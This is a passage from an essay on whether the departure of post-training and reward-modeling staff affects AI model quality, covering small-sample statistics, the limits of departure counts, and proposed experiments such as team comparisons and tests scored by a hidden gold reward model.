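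The number of relevant people is also very small. OpenAI lost four post-training leaders in nineteen months. Suppose a new model followed each departure and, for reasons unrelated to the departure, outsiders were equally likely to judge it better or worse than expected. They would judge all four models worse than expected one time in sixteen, or about 6% of the time. Even four disappointing models in a row would therefore miss the 5% threshold that researchers commonly use to rule out chance.

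Counting more departures would help only if the people who left had reward-modeling know-how. Job titles rarely show this, because a "member of technical staff" can be someone who fits reward models, writes rubrics or keeps the chips running. Public profiles also miss people who change jobs within a company. Zeki counted 13 departures among the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors, who worked on DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nolan also cites a report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors in the past year, some of them to its Gemini models. Counts of departures leave out these moves, even though the people reassigned took their skills to a new team.

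A better public dataset would start with what each person worked on. Anthropic's first paper on its assistant named the people who ran the preference-modeling experiments and those who built the training system. If all developers described contributions in that much detail, researchers could track reward-modeling staff separately and compare the companies they joined with similar companies that hired other specialists.

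Even then, the quality of a finished model would be a crude measure of one person's skill. Companies have more precise records in their own logs, such as who chose the settings for each run, how many runs failed, and how soon someone noticed that a rising score was misleading. With these, a company could compare a team that received an experienced recruit with one that did not:

effect of the recruit = improvement in the team with the recruit − improvement in the comparison team

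Suppose the first team needed 40 runs to reach a given rating from human judges before the recruit arrived and 25 afterwards, while the other team went from 40 to 32 over the same period. The first team saved 15 runs and the other saved 8, so the company could credit the recruit with the difference of 7. For the comparison to be fair, both teams would have to use the same raw model, data and computing budget. Managers would also have to choose the recruit's team at random, because they might otherwise pick the one that was about to improve anyway.

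An experiment could separate skill from remembered company secrets. Researchers would give an experienced post-trainer and a capable newcomer the same open model, the same public comparisons and the same number of chip hours. A "gold" reward model hidden from both would score the results, as in studies of overoptimization. If the experienced person stopped optimizing closer to the point where the gold score began to fall, the likely reason would be general judgment, since knowledge of a former employer's data would help little. Both participants would have to be unfamiliar with the gold model and its published results. A university could afford this with small models, but only a large company could check whether the same people also did better on the models it sells.
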